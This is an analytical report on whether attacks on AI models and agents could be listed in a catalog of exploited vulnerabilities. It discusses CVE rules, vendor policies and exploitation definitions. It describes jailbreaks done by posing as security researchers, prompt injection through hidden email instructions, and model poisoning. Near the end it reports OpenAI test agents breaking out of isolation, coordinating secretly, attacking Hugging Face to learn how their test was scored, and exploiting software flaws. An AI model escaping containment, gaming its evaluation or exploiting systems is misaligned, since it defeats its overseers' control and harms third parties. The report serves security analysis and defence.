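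That is close to an argument for a KEV catalog for AI, but organized differently. A KEV entry requires a CVE ID, and Bieringer and colleagues think such an ID gives too little information. They want each report to describe the model, the application and what the attacker did, because the same weakness can be dangerous in one application and harmless in another. A vision system that confuses red and green is a serious problem in a self-driving car but hardly matters in a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

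They also see practical obstacles to identifying a weakness precisely:

- The cause could be bad training data, weights taken from another company's model, or the code, and it may be impossible to prove which.
- Companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders often can't reproduce a reported problem.
- Attackers may need a new input for each attempt, which could produce far more incidents than ordinary bugs do.

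One suggestion for secret models is to find the underlying cause and demonstrate it on a public model, so that other developers can check their own. This would work only if the cause was the same in both models. The demonstration would also show only that a type of attack works, not whether the original product is still vulnerable to it.

### The CVE Program's AI working group

The CVE Program has been trying to decide how to treat AI models since the spring of 2024. At a workshop, members of its governing board sorted examples of possible AI vulnerabilities using a draft of the current rules. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for April 17, they saw no reason not to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models. NVIDIA's argument is compatible with this, since NVIDIA also accepts that a rare model deserves an ID, but the board members put no limit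 on how many models might.

A working group on AI grew out of the workshop. The *CVE Board Meeting Notes* for August describe four kinds of case it was considering. Flaws in AI tools were easy to handle, because CNAs could treat them like flaws in any other tool. It was less clear what to do about a model that gives bad answers or one used for a purpose it wasn't trained for. The group also asked how to record versions of AI services that change daily or more often.

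At a workshop for CNAs that October, the group said that a poor answer from a language model does not merit a CVE ID, but a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy might (CVE Program, 2024). The group noted that companies are generally not specific about what their models will refuse to produce, so a CNA often has no clear policy to compare the behavior with. It also discussed models that write insecure code. The same model will write secure code on other occasions, so someone would have to measure how often it does each.

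Progress after that was slow. In December 2024 a board member warned that outside organizations might define the scope of AI vulnerabilities if the program didn't, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Notes*. By May 2025 a draft of the guidance was circulating, and the group planned tags to mark AI-related records, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). On October 1, 2025, the group presented the board with a draft "playbook" for organizations that release products containing AI. The guidance covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files, according to that day's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, much as NVIDIA argues. The board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

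The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook. The minutes of four later board meetings, the last on January 21, 2026, don't mention it, though that is weak evidence by itself because the November 12 minutes include a complaint that working groups weren't sending regular updates. But the program has also shifted its attention to AI as a tool for finding bugs. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held on this in July 2026, participants described a rising workload at every stage from checking reports to assigning IDs. A pilot that would make AI companies CNAs also concerns the flaws those companies discover.

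CNAs therefore have to rely on the general rules and on accounts of the group's thinking. According to *No CVE, no problem*, Keller's blog post for the security company Zafran, the group thinks prompt injections that merely get past a filter that should have caught them generally don't qualify for a CVE ID, while those that lead to a familiar kind of harm, such as exposing personal data, can. This distinction follows from an existing rule that getting past a detector is not normally a vulnerability, unless the product explicitly claims to detect that particular pattern.

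### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Even with a clear definition, the companies that make the models would have much of the say over what gets an ID, because a vendor that is a CNA gets the first chance to assign IDs for its own products. OpenAI is a CNA, and its November 2025 policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage policies (OpenAI, 2025). It asks people to report these through other channels.

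The policy also generally excludes problems on OpenAI's own servers. The company assigns CVE IDs mainly for software it distributes, such as programs that run on a customer's computer. This exclusion probably matters more for a catalog than the exclusion of jailbreaks, because most people use OpenAI's models through its servers. A prompt injection that made ChatGPT leak a customer's files could be a security vulnerability by anyone's definition and still get no ID. Keller mentions seven such problems in ChatGPT that could have exposed personal data, and says such cases typically don't get an ID.

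OpenAI has a reasonable case, since it can fix its servers without customers having to install anything. But Microsoft began issuing CVE IDs in June 2024 for critical cloud flaws that customers don't need to act on, and Google has since announced a similar practice. Their customers can at least find out that a flaw existed and check whether anyone used it against them.

A vendor's refusal to assign an ID is not always final. If the problem is already public, an organization higher up in the CVE Program has to decide whether it is a vulnerability, and can direct another CNA to assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January 7 describe an unnamed case in which a vendor did not at first consider a reported problem a vulnerability. After a dispute, the CNA that had taken up the researcher's report published the record itself. Board members agreed that what counts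 as a vulnerability can be ambiguous even under the existing guidance.

OpenAI's policy is unusually detailed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the vulnerability policies of 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. About 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The paper sorts the companies into three groups. Proactive companies, which make up 17% and are mostly model makers, explain which reports about AI they accept. Another 44% accept reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 39% either reject reports about AI or have no way to receive them.

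Policies that addressed AI tended to accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Copying a model was in scope in 90% of cases, misleading a model with altered inputs in 80% and prompt injection in 71%, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 events from the AI Incident Database involving the same companies. Most of those events concerned harmful content, which the policies were less likely to cover.

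These figures measure which reports companies are willing to receive, and a company can accept a report, and even pay for it, without publishing an identifier. They do suggest that most companies treat prompt injection, but not jailbreaks, as a security problem. The CVE working group was moving toward roughly the same distinction.

### AI-related flaws already on the CVE list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories using several AI agents, some of which criticized the classifications that others proposed. More than 98% of the records had no connection to AI. About 1.05% were "AI supply chain" vulnerabilities, which are conventional bugs in software used to build or run AI. The remaining 0.52% or so were "adversarial AI", meaning attacks aimed at how a model learns or responds. The system matched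 the adversarial records to attack types in a NIST classification.

This comes to about 1,300 supply chain flaws and 670 adversarial ones. The adversarial records mostly date from 2024 onward, and several of NIST's attack types are rare among them. The total share, about 1.57%, is well below the 4.42% that Trend Micro found for 2025 alone. But Maugeri's count covers earlier years, when there was less AI software, and the two counts may use different definitions of "AI-related".

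The 670 records show that CNAs have found ways to write entries for attacks on a model's behavior, but those entries don't necessarily name a model. A prompt injection in a coding tool, for example, can count as adversarial AI even if the affected product is the tool. The system also used only the records, many of which are brief, so Maugeri recommends that future work use the full advisories as well.

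### Four cases

A catalog keeper would have to decide what each entry names, which versions it covers, and when two reports describe the same weakness. These decisions are much harder for some types of weakness than for others.

#### A bug in a model-serving framework

Keller notes that several bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server received ordinary CVE IDs and updates. Each CVE entry names Triton and covers every version before the fix. Two reports describe the same bug if one code change would fix both. If other products contain the same faulty code, the same CVE ID covers them too.

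Some older file formats let a model file run malicious code when someone opens it, and these cases are slightly harder to classify. A report may well name the model, since that is what the victim downloaded, but the same attack would work with any model in that format, and a safer format would prevent it. NVIDIA would assign the ID to the framework, which seems right.

#### A prompt injection against one application

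The Cursor flaw from the previous section (CVE-2025-32018) let an attacker's instructions make the coding agent write files where it shouldn't. The entry lists Cursor as the affected product, with versions up to the one in which the vendor restricted the agent. Two researchers who use different text to cause the same forbidden action have found the same vulnerability if one restriction would stop both. If one of them instead got the agent to send private data to a website, and stopping that needed a separate change, that would be a second vulnerability.

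This works because the entry describes what the application let the model do. Piao and colleagues describe a view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks data is a vulnerability whether it reaches the data through a database or a language model. On that view, nobody has to decide whether the model itself was at fault.

Applications that run only on the vendor's servers are harder to catalog, because customers never see a version number and the vendor may change the product several times a day. But CVE records can identify affected products by date as well as by version, and the CVE program has a tag for products offered only as hosted services. An entry could state, for example, that an assistant was vulnerable from March 3 to March 19. Usually only the vendor knows the dates, so the entry depends on its cooperation, and its policy is the main obstacle to naming weaknesses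 in hosted assistants.

#### A jailbreak that works on many models

Suppose researchers find a way of phrasing requests that gets ten models from four companies to answer questions they should refuse, and it has thirty variations. A catalog entry could name a specific phrasing, the general method, or each of the ten models.

Under the CVE rules, products that don't share vulnerable code should get separate IDs, which suggests ten, one for each model. A company that trains its model to refuse one of the thirty variations might stop all the others or only a few, and it usually can't tell in advance. A CNA that is unsure whether two flaws need separate fixes should treat them as one, so each model would probably get a single entry. Each of the ten entries would then record only that the model can be jailbroken. Nearly every other model would qualify for the same entry, which is the outcome NVIDIA's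 second question is meant to prevent.

Whether a version is affected would also be a matter of degree. A model might comply with a request 60% of the time before an update and 4% afterward, and the catalog's keeper would have to choose the rate below which it no longer counted as vulnerable. Testers can measure such rates, and AVID's "detection" grade already depends on such a threshold. But different testers would use different sets of questions and get different results, which would give a company that disliked its entry many grounds to dispute it.

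It is also doubtful whether a jailbreak violates a security policy. The developer clearly doesn't want the model to answer, but the attacker may not have gained access to anyone's data or computer. The failure of a filter that a developer advertised as blocking one specific type of request would be most likely to count as a vulnerability, because the rule about detectors makes an exception for explicit claims.

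It would make more sense to give the method itself an entry and list the models on which it works. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AVID's structure allows something similar, since one vulnerability can have several reports. The catalog's keeper would still have to judge how different two phrasings must be to count as different methods, but MITRE makes the same kind of judgment whenever it adds a technique to ATLAS. These entries would be more specific than those in ATLAS and less specific than those in CVE, and they would not meet the KEV catalog's first criterion, which requires a CVE ID.

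#### A poisoned model file

A poisoned model is much easier to identify in a catalog. The entry could give the model's name, the place where people downloaded it, and the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. The affected versions are that file and exact copies of it. If the fingerprints in two reports match, the reports describe the same poisoned model, even if the researchers noticed different triggers or harms. This is presumably why NVIDIA makes an exception for poisoned models.

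The fingerprint stops being useful once people modify the model. Users of open-weight models often train them further or compress them to run on smaller computers. Either change produces a file with a new fingerprint, but the planted behavior may survive. The entry would need to list known modified versions, or at least warn that some may exist. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies record which version of a model or dataset they have built on, so that they can trace a problem through the supply chain. Without such records, a company that gets a poisoned model through intermediaries might never learn that the entry applies to its product.

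Palo Alto Networks also wants to list poisoned datasets, which pose the same difficulty to a greater degree. The catalog's keeper can easily name a dataset and its version, but the models at risk are all those trained on it, and often only their developers know which models those are.

NVIDIA's exception also covers only deliberate poisoning, and it is hard to tell intent from a file. A model might respond strangely to certain words because of an attacker or because of poor, unchecked training data. Bieringer and colleagues add that even finding malicious examples in the training set may not prove that the poisoning worked. A catalog's keeper could therefore know exactly which file is suspicious but not whether anyone had attacked it.

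## What counts as active exploitation, and which AI cases meet it

Even when a catalog's keeper can identify a weakness exactly, for example by the fingerprint of a poisoned model file, an entry would still need evidence that an attacker has used it. CISA and the European Union have each defined active exploitation for ordinary software. Their definitions work well enough for the programs around AI models, and CISA has listed at least a dozen exploited flaws in such programs. But the definitions leave basic questions open for the models themselves, such as whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot counts as an attacker.

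### CISA's definition

CISA considers a vulnerability actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an actor ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. The actor must have meant to succeed, and the attack must have happened in the wild, not as an exercise.

CISA treats a flaw as exploited even if the attempt fails, for example because the target never had the flaw, or succeeds only on a honeypot. This is sensible, because someone who attacks a safe machine will probably go on to attack a vulnerable one. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't count, and neither does security research or a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. CISA accepts that publishing a proof of concept can make attacks more likely, but it waits for an attack before listing the flaw.

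CISA uses commercial sources as well as reports and public ones. SecurityWeek reports that the agency buys subscriptions to threat intelligence services, which collect honeypot detections and malware sightings.

Checking all this takes time. The security blogger Jericho, in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* (2024), calls CISA's standards great but says the delay makes the catalog lag behind mass exploitation of some flaws. Organizations that rely on the catalog can be worse off than those that use a source with a looser definition of exploitation.

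The security company VulnCheck keeps one of the looser lists. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counts 495 flaws that VulnCheck identified as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. CISA added 146 in the same period, according to monthly figures from KBY Technologies. A third of VulnCheck's flaws were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins, so part of the difference may come from what CISA chooses to look at. But VulnCheck also saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Attacks on decoys meet CISA's definition, so the other 49 must be missing for some other reason, such as the time it takes to check a report or the need for a clear remediation.

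CISA doesn't seem to take "malicious code" literally. In late August 2026 it listed a flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud. The flaw lets an outsider who knows someone's username read, change or delete that person's files (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*). The attacker doesn't have to run any code on the server. CISA apparently requires only that an attacker make a system do something its owner has not allowed.

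### The definition in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital components, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. It defines these as vulnerabilities for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them in a system without the owner's permission. The preamble describes these as cases where a security breach affected the manufacturer's users or other people, and it excludes flaws found through good-faith testing.

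This definition is close to CISA's, but it doesn't mention code, which makes it easier to apply to a model that responds to text. It is otherwise narrower, since the attacker must be malicious, whereas CISA requires only that the actor meant to succeed. The law also refers to a vulnerability that someone has exploited, so a failed attempt probably doesn't count. A successful attack on a honeypot is harder to classify, because the attacker did exploit the flaw, but the owner set up the machine to attract attacks and no user suffered a breach.

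### Applying the definitions to models

The wording about code is the smallest obstacle, since the EU avoids it and CISA already lists flaws that attackers exploit without running code. Deciding whether the attacker had permission is harder, and getting evidence is harder still.

#### Permission

A flaw in AI software usually has a clear boundary that the attacker crossed. Langflow is a good test because it deliberately lets its users run code on the server. Researchers quoted in Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* wondered why the program distinguished between ordinary users and "superusers" at all, since both could run code. The fix for the 2025 flaw put the vulnerable function behind a login. The attackers' use of it was harmful only because they were outsiders.

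A hosted chatbot also requires a login, but people who jailbreak it have normally logged in as ordinary users. They are breaking the terms of use, and it is debatable whether that amounts to exploiting the system without permission. Counting every such breach would bring trivial cases into the catalog, such as getting a chatbot to write a rude limerick, while counting none would exclude every jailbreak by a customer, including one that helps a criminal write malware.

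Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer owns that system, so they can jailbreak it or train out its refusals without wronging any owner. This is not exploitation under either definition, however dangerous the result may be for others.

Prompt injection fits much better because the victim and the attacker are different people. For example, a company's assistant may read an email and follow hidden instructions in it, even though the company never allowed the sender to direct the assistant. This meets the EU's definition, and it meets CISA's if the attacker's text counts as malicious code.

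A poisoned model falls in between. The victim chose to install it but did not agree to the hidden behavior. If the file contains malicious code that runs when someone opens it, the attack happens then, and an investigator can find traces of it. If the behavior waits for a trigger, the attacker may never have carried out the attack, and the catalog's keeper would then have evidence of tampering but not of exploitation.

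#### Evidence

Anyone can gather evidence of attacks on AI software. Microsoft and Wiz each saw attacks on LiteLLM, and VulnCheck runs its own vulnerable copies of Langflow. A security company can set up a decoy gateway but not a decoy of a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini, so only the provider and the customer can see the conversations in which people attack those models. With prompt injection, the company that runs the assistant may have its own logs, though it may not notice that anything went wrong.

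Accepting evidence that comes only from the model provider would be consistent with CISA's practice, because CISA already trusts a vendor's notice about its own product. But a model provider that keeps quiet about an attack is much less likely than a software vendor to have an outside company such as Microsoft or Wiz report it first.

The exclusion of research is also hard to apply. Companies pay people to jailbreak their models, and hobbyists do it for fun. A provider can see a jailbreak's text and the account in its logs but has to guess the purpose. Attackers take advantage of this. In November 2025 Google described a hacking group with links to China that got help from Gemini by posing as a participant in a security contest.

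CISA's rule that failed attempts count as active exploitation would also be a problem for AI models. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers had tried publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini and failed. If a jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, CISA's rule would make these attempts active exploitation. The rule works for software because some other machine will have the flaw the attacker was looking for. But the catalog's keeper would have to test whether an old jailbreak still works on any current model.

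### AI software in the KEV catalog

The definitions work for AI software, and CISA has used its own often enough to fill a table. These are the entries for software that people use mainly to build or run AI, or that CISA listed while attackers were targeting AI systems:

| Product | Used for | CVE ID | Listed | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | building AI applications | CVE-2025-3248 | May 2025 | missing login check |
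| Langflow | | CVE-2026-33017 | March 2026 | code injection |
| Marimo | notebooks for data science and AI | CVE-2026-39987 | 2026 | outsiders can run code |
| LiteLLM | passing requests to models | CVE-2026-42208 | 2026 | database query injection |
| Langflow | | CVE-2026-9198 | August 2026 | code injection |
| Ray | spreading AI workloads over many computers | CVE-2025-62593 | August 2026 | code execution through a developer's browser |
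| MLflow | managing machine-learning projects | CVE-2026-64849 | August 2026 | server sends requests for outsiders |
| LiteLLM | | CVE-2026-59822 | September 2026 | faulty login check |
| Kestra | running automated workflows | CVE-2026-49869 | September 2026 | command injection |
| Starlette | building web services | CVE-2026-48710 | September 2026 | misread web requests |
| GPUStack | managing AI models on a company's own machines | CVE-2026-102895 | November 2026 | faulty login check |
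| LiteLLM | | CVE-2026-40217 | November 2026 | unprotected second way in |

That makes twelve of the 1,814 entries that 0dayNews counted in early December 2026, or about 0.7%. The share is rising. Only one of the twelve was among the 1,484 entries in the catalog at the end of 2025, according to heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. The other eleven make up 3.4% of the 324 flaws that KBY Technologies counted for 2026 up to November 27. Without Kestra and Starlette, which also have many uses outside AI, the 2026 share is 2.8%.

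The count of twelve is probably too low. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* also lists n8n, a tool for automating work with AI agents, but the tracker mixes CISA's entries with flaws from other sources. The evidence for two of the twelve is thinner than for the rest. The LiteLLM query flaw appears in a copy of a CISA notice, thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*, and the Marimo entry appears in a security newsletter, Security Unlocked's *The Advisory Is the Starting Gun*.

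The time between disclosure and listing varies widely. Security Unlocked reports that attackers exploited the Marimo flaw within 10 hours of the public advisory. The Ray flaw became public in November 2025, and CISA listed it nine months later. This flaw, which is separate from the older, disputed Ray feature, endangered developers who ran Ray on their own computers and visited a malicious website, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Federal agencies had three days to fix it. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026) reports the same deadline for the GPUStack flaw.

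In all twelve cases the mistake is in ordinary code, and an attacker could exploit it without prompting the model. Where the attackers' aims are known, they are the usual ones. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that attackers used the MLflow flaw to steal cloud credentials. VulnCheck saw attackers use two other Langflow flaws to collect credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to install cryptocurrency miners. CISA had listed neither flaw when VulnCheck published its findings. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems and had seen attackers use 10 of them on its own decoys.

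### How many AI flaws attackers use

Expel, which monitors companies' networks for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 CVE IDs from 50 makers of AI products and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or a little over fifty. CISA gave a similar share for all software when it created the KEV catalog, though CISA counted only flaws that attackers had used.

Expel's evidence includes not only attacks but also proofs of concept, which CISA excludes, and scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Those scores estimate how likely it is that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and don't show that anyone already has. For one of the flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Expel lists a demonstration on GitHub as the evidence.

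Expel's detailed figures are also odd. It profiles ten products, including Claude, Ollama and LangChain. For nine of them, it reports exactly three flaws with exploit evidence and describes a top three. For the tenth, Langflow, it reports six and describes a top six. These figures seem to reflect how many flaws Expel chose to discuss rather than a full count.

The true share under CISA's definition is therefore probably lower than 4.2%. How much lower depends on which flaws count as AI-related. Trend Micro counts 6,086 such CVE IDs, almost five times as many as Expel, and CISA's twelve entries would be 0.2% of those. For software in general, VulnCheck reports that newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 amounted to 1.4% of the CVE IDs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, because disclosures are growing faster than attacks.

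These figures suggest that the main reason for having a KEV catalog applies to AI software too. They don't show that AI software is unusually safe, since attackers often start using a flaw months after its disclosure and many of these flaws are recent.

### Confirmed attacks on models and agents

The evidence on weaknesses in the models themselves comes from MITRE ATLAS case studies and from large AI companies' reports on the misuse of their products.

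#### The Shanghai tax fraud

One of the oldest and best-documented attacks on a model began in 2018, when two people in China started using other people's photographs to get past the face recognition that protected Shanghai's tax system. They posed as a legitimate business and issued false invoices worth about $77 million. The case ended in criminal charges, so the evidence had to satisfy prosecutors and not only a security company. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, reported the case to ATLAS.

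The tax fraud meets the EU's definition of exploitation, since the fraudsters were malicious and acted without the tax authority's permission. It meets CISA's definition only if one again overlooks that no malicious code ran on the tax system. But it would have made a poor catalog entry, because the model served one government system, there was no CVE ID, and by the time the public heard of the fraud nobody else could have acted on a warning about it. The attackers also needed a way to feed false pictures into the phone's camera, so the model was only one of the weaknesses they used.

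#### OpenClaw

When Sundar announced MITRE's investigation of the OpenClaw agent in February 2026, he called the events it covered "incidents", but security researchers carried out several of them. One researcher uploaded a poisoned add-on to a public library to show that people would install it.

Those installations happened on real people's computers without their knowledge, so the case is closer to an attack than a laboratory test is. But the researcher wanted to warn users, and both definitions exclude such work. Someone else could have uploaded a harmful add-on by the same route, and the catalog's maintainers would then have had to tell the two apart.

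Real attackers have probably exploited OpenClaw as well. Expel cites news of malware, data leaks and stolen access keys linked to OpenClaw's flaws, but it found less activity than earlier in 2026. Expel tracks about a hundred CVE IDs for OpenClaw, and the ones it ranks highest are ordinary bugs with updates available. CISA could list such bugs without any new rules.

#### The companies' misuse reports

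Anthropic, Google and OpenAI periodically report on criminals and state-backed hackers they have caught using their models. Most of this misuse exploits no vulnerability. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to translate an email, for example, is using the product as intended. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had. Most cases in these reports would therefore not qualify for the catalog.

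In some cases the attackers did have to defeat a safeguard. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code to break into organizations around the world. It reported in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, targeting about thirty organizations and getting into a small number. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers posed as a security company doing defensive work.

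The organizations in this case suffered ordinary break-ins, and whatever flaws the attackers used there count as actively exploited under both definitions. Anthropic suffered a jailbreak by people with accounts on its service, and it is doubtful whether this meets either definition. The jailbreak is the part relevant to a catalog of model weaknesses. All the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, which warned the targets and told the authorities, but outside researchers complained that it published no technical details that others could check.

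Another type of attack copies a model by querying it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Google described a smaller campaign of this type against Gemini that month. Company policies accept this type of attack as a security problem more often than any other, according to the survey by Piao and colleagues.

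Permission is easier to judge here than with a jailbreak, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and the accounts relied on false information. But each exchange was ordinary on its own, so the "exploit" consisted of the number and pattern of requests. Only Anthropic could see that pattern, and the accused companies had an obvious interest in denying it.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

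In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The agents also exploited flaws in ordinary software. Soon after the incident became public, OpenAI said the agents had found and used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Paganini adds that in a separate episode on July 19, some agents noticed that one of OpenAI's own machines had a vulnerable Linux kernel. They adapted an already public exploit and took full control of the machine.

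CISA listed both flaws in late August, in the same batch as the ownCloud flaw. According to Hayes (2026), in *CISA Adds Linux Kernel + JFrog Artifactory CVEs to KEV*, OpenAI had published its full account of the incident on August 26, a day before the listing. Hayes, whose article is on a news site that appears to use AI writers, calls the entries the US government's first official acknowledgment that AI agents exploit vulnerabilities.

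#### What CISA confirmed

The established outlets don't go that far. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reports for SecurityWeek that OpenAI's agents exploited both flaws and that CISA has listed both. Paganini also reports the two stories side by side. According to CyberExperts, CISA's announcement gave "evidence of active exploitation" as the reason for listing them. That standard phrase, which CISA (2026) had also used on August 18 for four flaws in Microsoft, Apple and Broadcom products, does not identify the attackers.

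Hayes also argues that both flaws fall into the most urgent category because agents had used them to gain total control. The deadlines are inconsistent with this, since agencies had until August 30 to fix the Linux flaw but until September 10 to fix the Artifactory flaw. Under the June 2026 directive, the attacker's identity does not affect the deadline.

OpenAI's report still likely prompted at least one of the listings. The agents found the Artifactory flaw themselves, its severity score is only 5.3, and CISA acted a day after the report. The case for the Linux flaw is weaker, because an exploit was public by July 19 and human attackers could have been using it too. CISA listed a different Artifactory flaw on September 2, so it may have had other reasons to look at that product.

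#### Does it fit the definition?

If OpenAI's agents were the only ones to exploit the flaws, CISA's decision to list the flaws would need some justification. CISA's explanation of the catalog describes exploitation as the use of malicious code by "an individual", and its 2021 directive required exploitation "by a threat actor". An AI agent isn't an individual, and OpenAI wasn't trying to harm anyone. One could also argue that the episode was security research, which CISA excludes.

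Overall, though, the case fits the definition better than most attacks on models do. Someone or something ran an exploit on a real system and meant it to succeed. OpenAI had agreed to test its agents but not to let them take over its machines, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any of it. The research exclusion protects people who examine a flaw under controlled conditions, and by then the conditions were no longer controlled.

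The EU's definition is harder to meet because it requires a malicious actor. An AI agent that breaks into a computer to learn how its test is scored may or may not be malicious, and the law's drafters evidently had people in mind. A manufacturer in JFrog's position would still have good reason to report such a case, since a criminal could use the same flaw.

Listing the flaws was probably right for that reason too. An agency that runs Artifactory needs the same update whether the attacker was a person or a program. But the case isn't evidence that attackers exploit weaknesses in AI models. CISA listed flaws in Artifactory and Linux, and the models were the attackers. No one has reported that an outsider tampered with the agents or misled them. The agents' behavior belongs in an incident database, and a catalog of exploited model weaknesses would have had nothing to list.

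### The cases compared

The table applies both definitions to the main cases. "Probably" in CISA's column means the case fits if an attack without malicious code can count, as one did for ownCloud. The answers for the jailbreaks and the copying also depend on the weakness being a vulnerability, which many companies dispute.

| Case | Date | Who confirmed it, and how | CISA's definition | EU definition |
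|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM login flaw | listed September 2026 | CISA, from unpublished evidence | yes | yes, if the attack got through |
| Two Langflow flaws not in the KEV catalog | first half of 2026 | VulnCheck, from attacks on its decoys | yes | unclear, since the reported victims were decoys |
| Shanghai tax fraud | from 2018 | Chinese prosecutors; Ant Group reported it to ATLAS | probably | yes |
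| Poisoned OpenClaw add-on | early 2026 | the researcher who made it | no, research | no, good-faith testing |
| Jailbreak attempts on Gemini | reported January 2025 | Google, from its own logs | only if a customer can lack permission | no, the attempts failed |
| Jailbreak of Claude in the espionage campaign | September 2025 | Anthropic, from its own logs | only if a customer can lack permission | only if a customer can lack permission |
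| Copying of Claude through false accounts | reported February 2026 | Anthropic, from its own logs | probably | probably |
| Linux flaw used by OpenAI's agents | July 19, 2026 | OpenAI, in its report on the incident | yes, if an AI agent can be the actor | unclear, since the agents may not count as malicious |

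## What defenders could do with an entry

A well-supported entry is still useless to readers who can't act on it. There is little direct evidence on how people would respond to entries about AI models, but the KEV catalog gives some idea of how much a public list changes what defenders do.

### The effect of a listing on repairs

Organizations fix flaws listed in the KEV catalog sooner than other flaws. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) estimated a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the rest. The data covered more than a million organizations in 2023 and came from Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet. Many flaws were still open when the study ended, so Edwards used survival analysis, which accounts for unfinished repairs when estimating repair times. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the listed flaws, nearly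 all in systems that face the internet, so the comparison leaves out most software on office computers.

It is much less clear that the catalog caused the difference. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were rated critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organizations tend to fix critical flaws sooner anyway. Organizations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones among those rated critical and 1.8 times faster among those rated high, but there was almost no difference among those rated medium. A listing ought to matter most for medium flaws, which defenders would otherwise put off, so something else probably explains much of the difference. One possible cause is publicity, since vendors and journalists often warn about a flaw that attackers are using whether or not CISA lists it. Edwards also measured repair time from when Bitsight first detected a flaw at an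 organization, not from when CISA listed it, so some repairs may have come before the listing.

The figures on deadlines are better evidence. Federal agencies, which have to obey CISA, fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organizations. For critical flaws due within a week, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time and other organizations 34.2%. Severity doesn't explain that gap, since the flaws had the same rating and deadline, though agencies may differ from companies in other ways. Across all organizations, only 40% of repairs were on time. An order to fix flaws seems to add a good deal to the effect of information alone, and a voluntary list of AI weaknesses would not include one.

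Defenders have fallen further behind since then. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations for its yearly data breach report and found that they had fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CISA cited the decline when it replaced its old directive in June 2026.

The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data, and Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes slower patching to the volume of work, not a lack of effort. Qualys counts each copy of a listed flaw on each system, and its count grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though some of the growth could come from a longer catalog or more Qualys customers. Organizations closed more of these cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the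 flaw, up from 27% in 2024 and roughly the same as in 2023. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and recommends automation, which Qualys sells.

The organizations that do best in Abbasi's data use public warnings to guess which flaws attackers will turn to, and fix those first without waiting for CISA to list them. In 2025, defenders across all organizations had fixed 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6% a year earlier. The catalog is therefore most useful to organizations that can't work out which flaws matter but can act quickly once told.

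Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, thinks many readers misunderstand the list. In a 2026 analysis for the security company runZero, Beardsley calculated that only 483 of the 1,488 flaws then in the catalog, or 32%, would let an outsider break straight into a system without a login or the victim's help. Attackers use the others in different ways, such as to gain more control once inside. Beardsley sees the catalog as a tool for setting priorities and advises organizations outside the federal government not to treat every entry as equally urgent.

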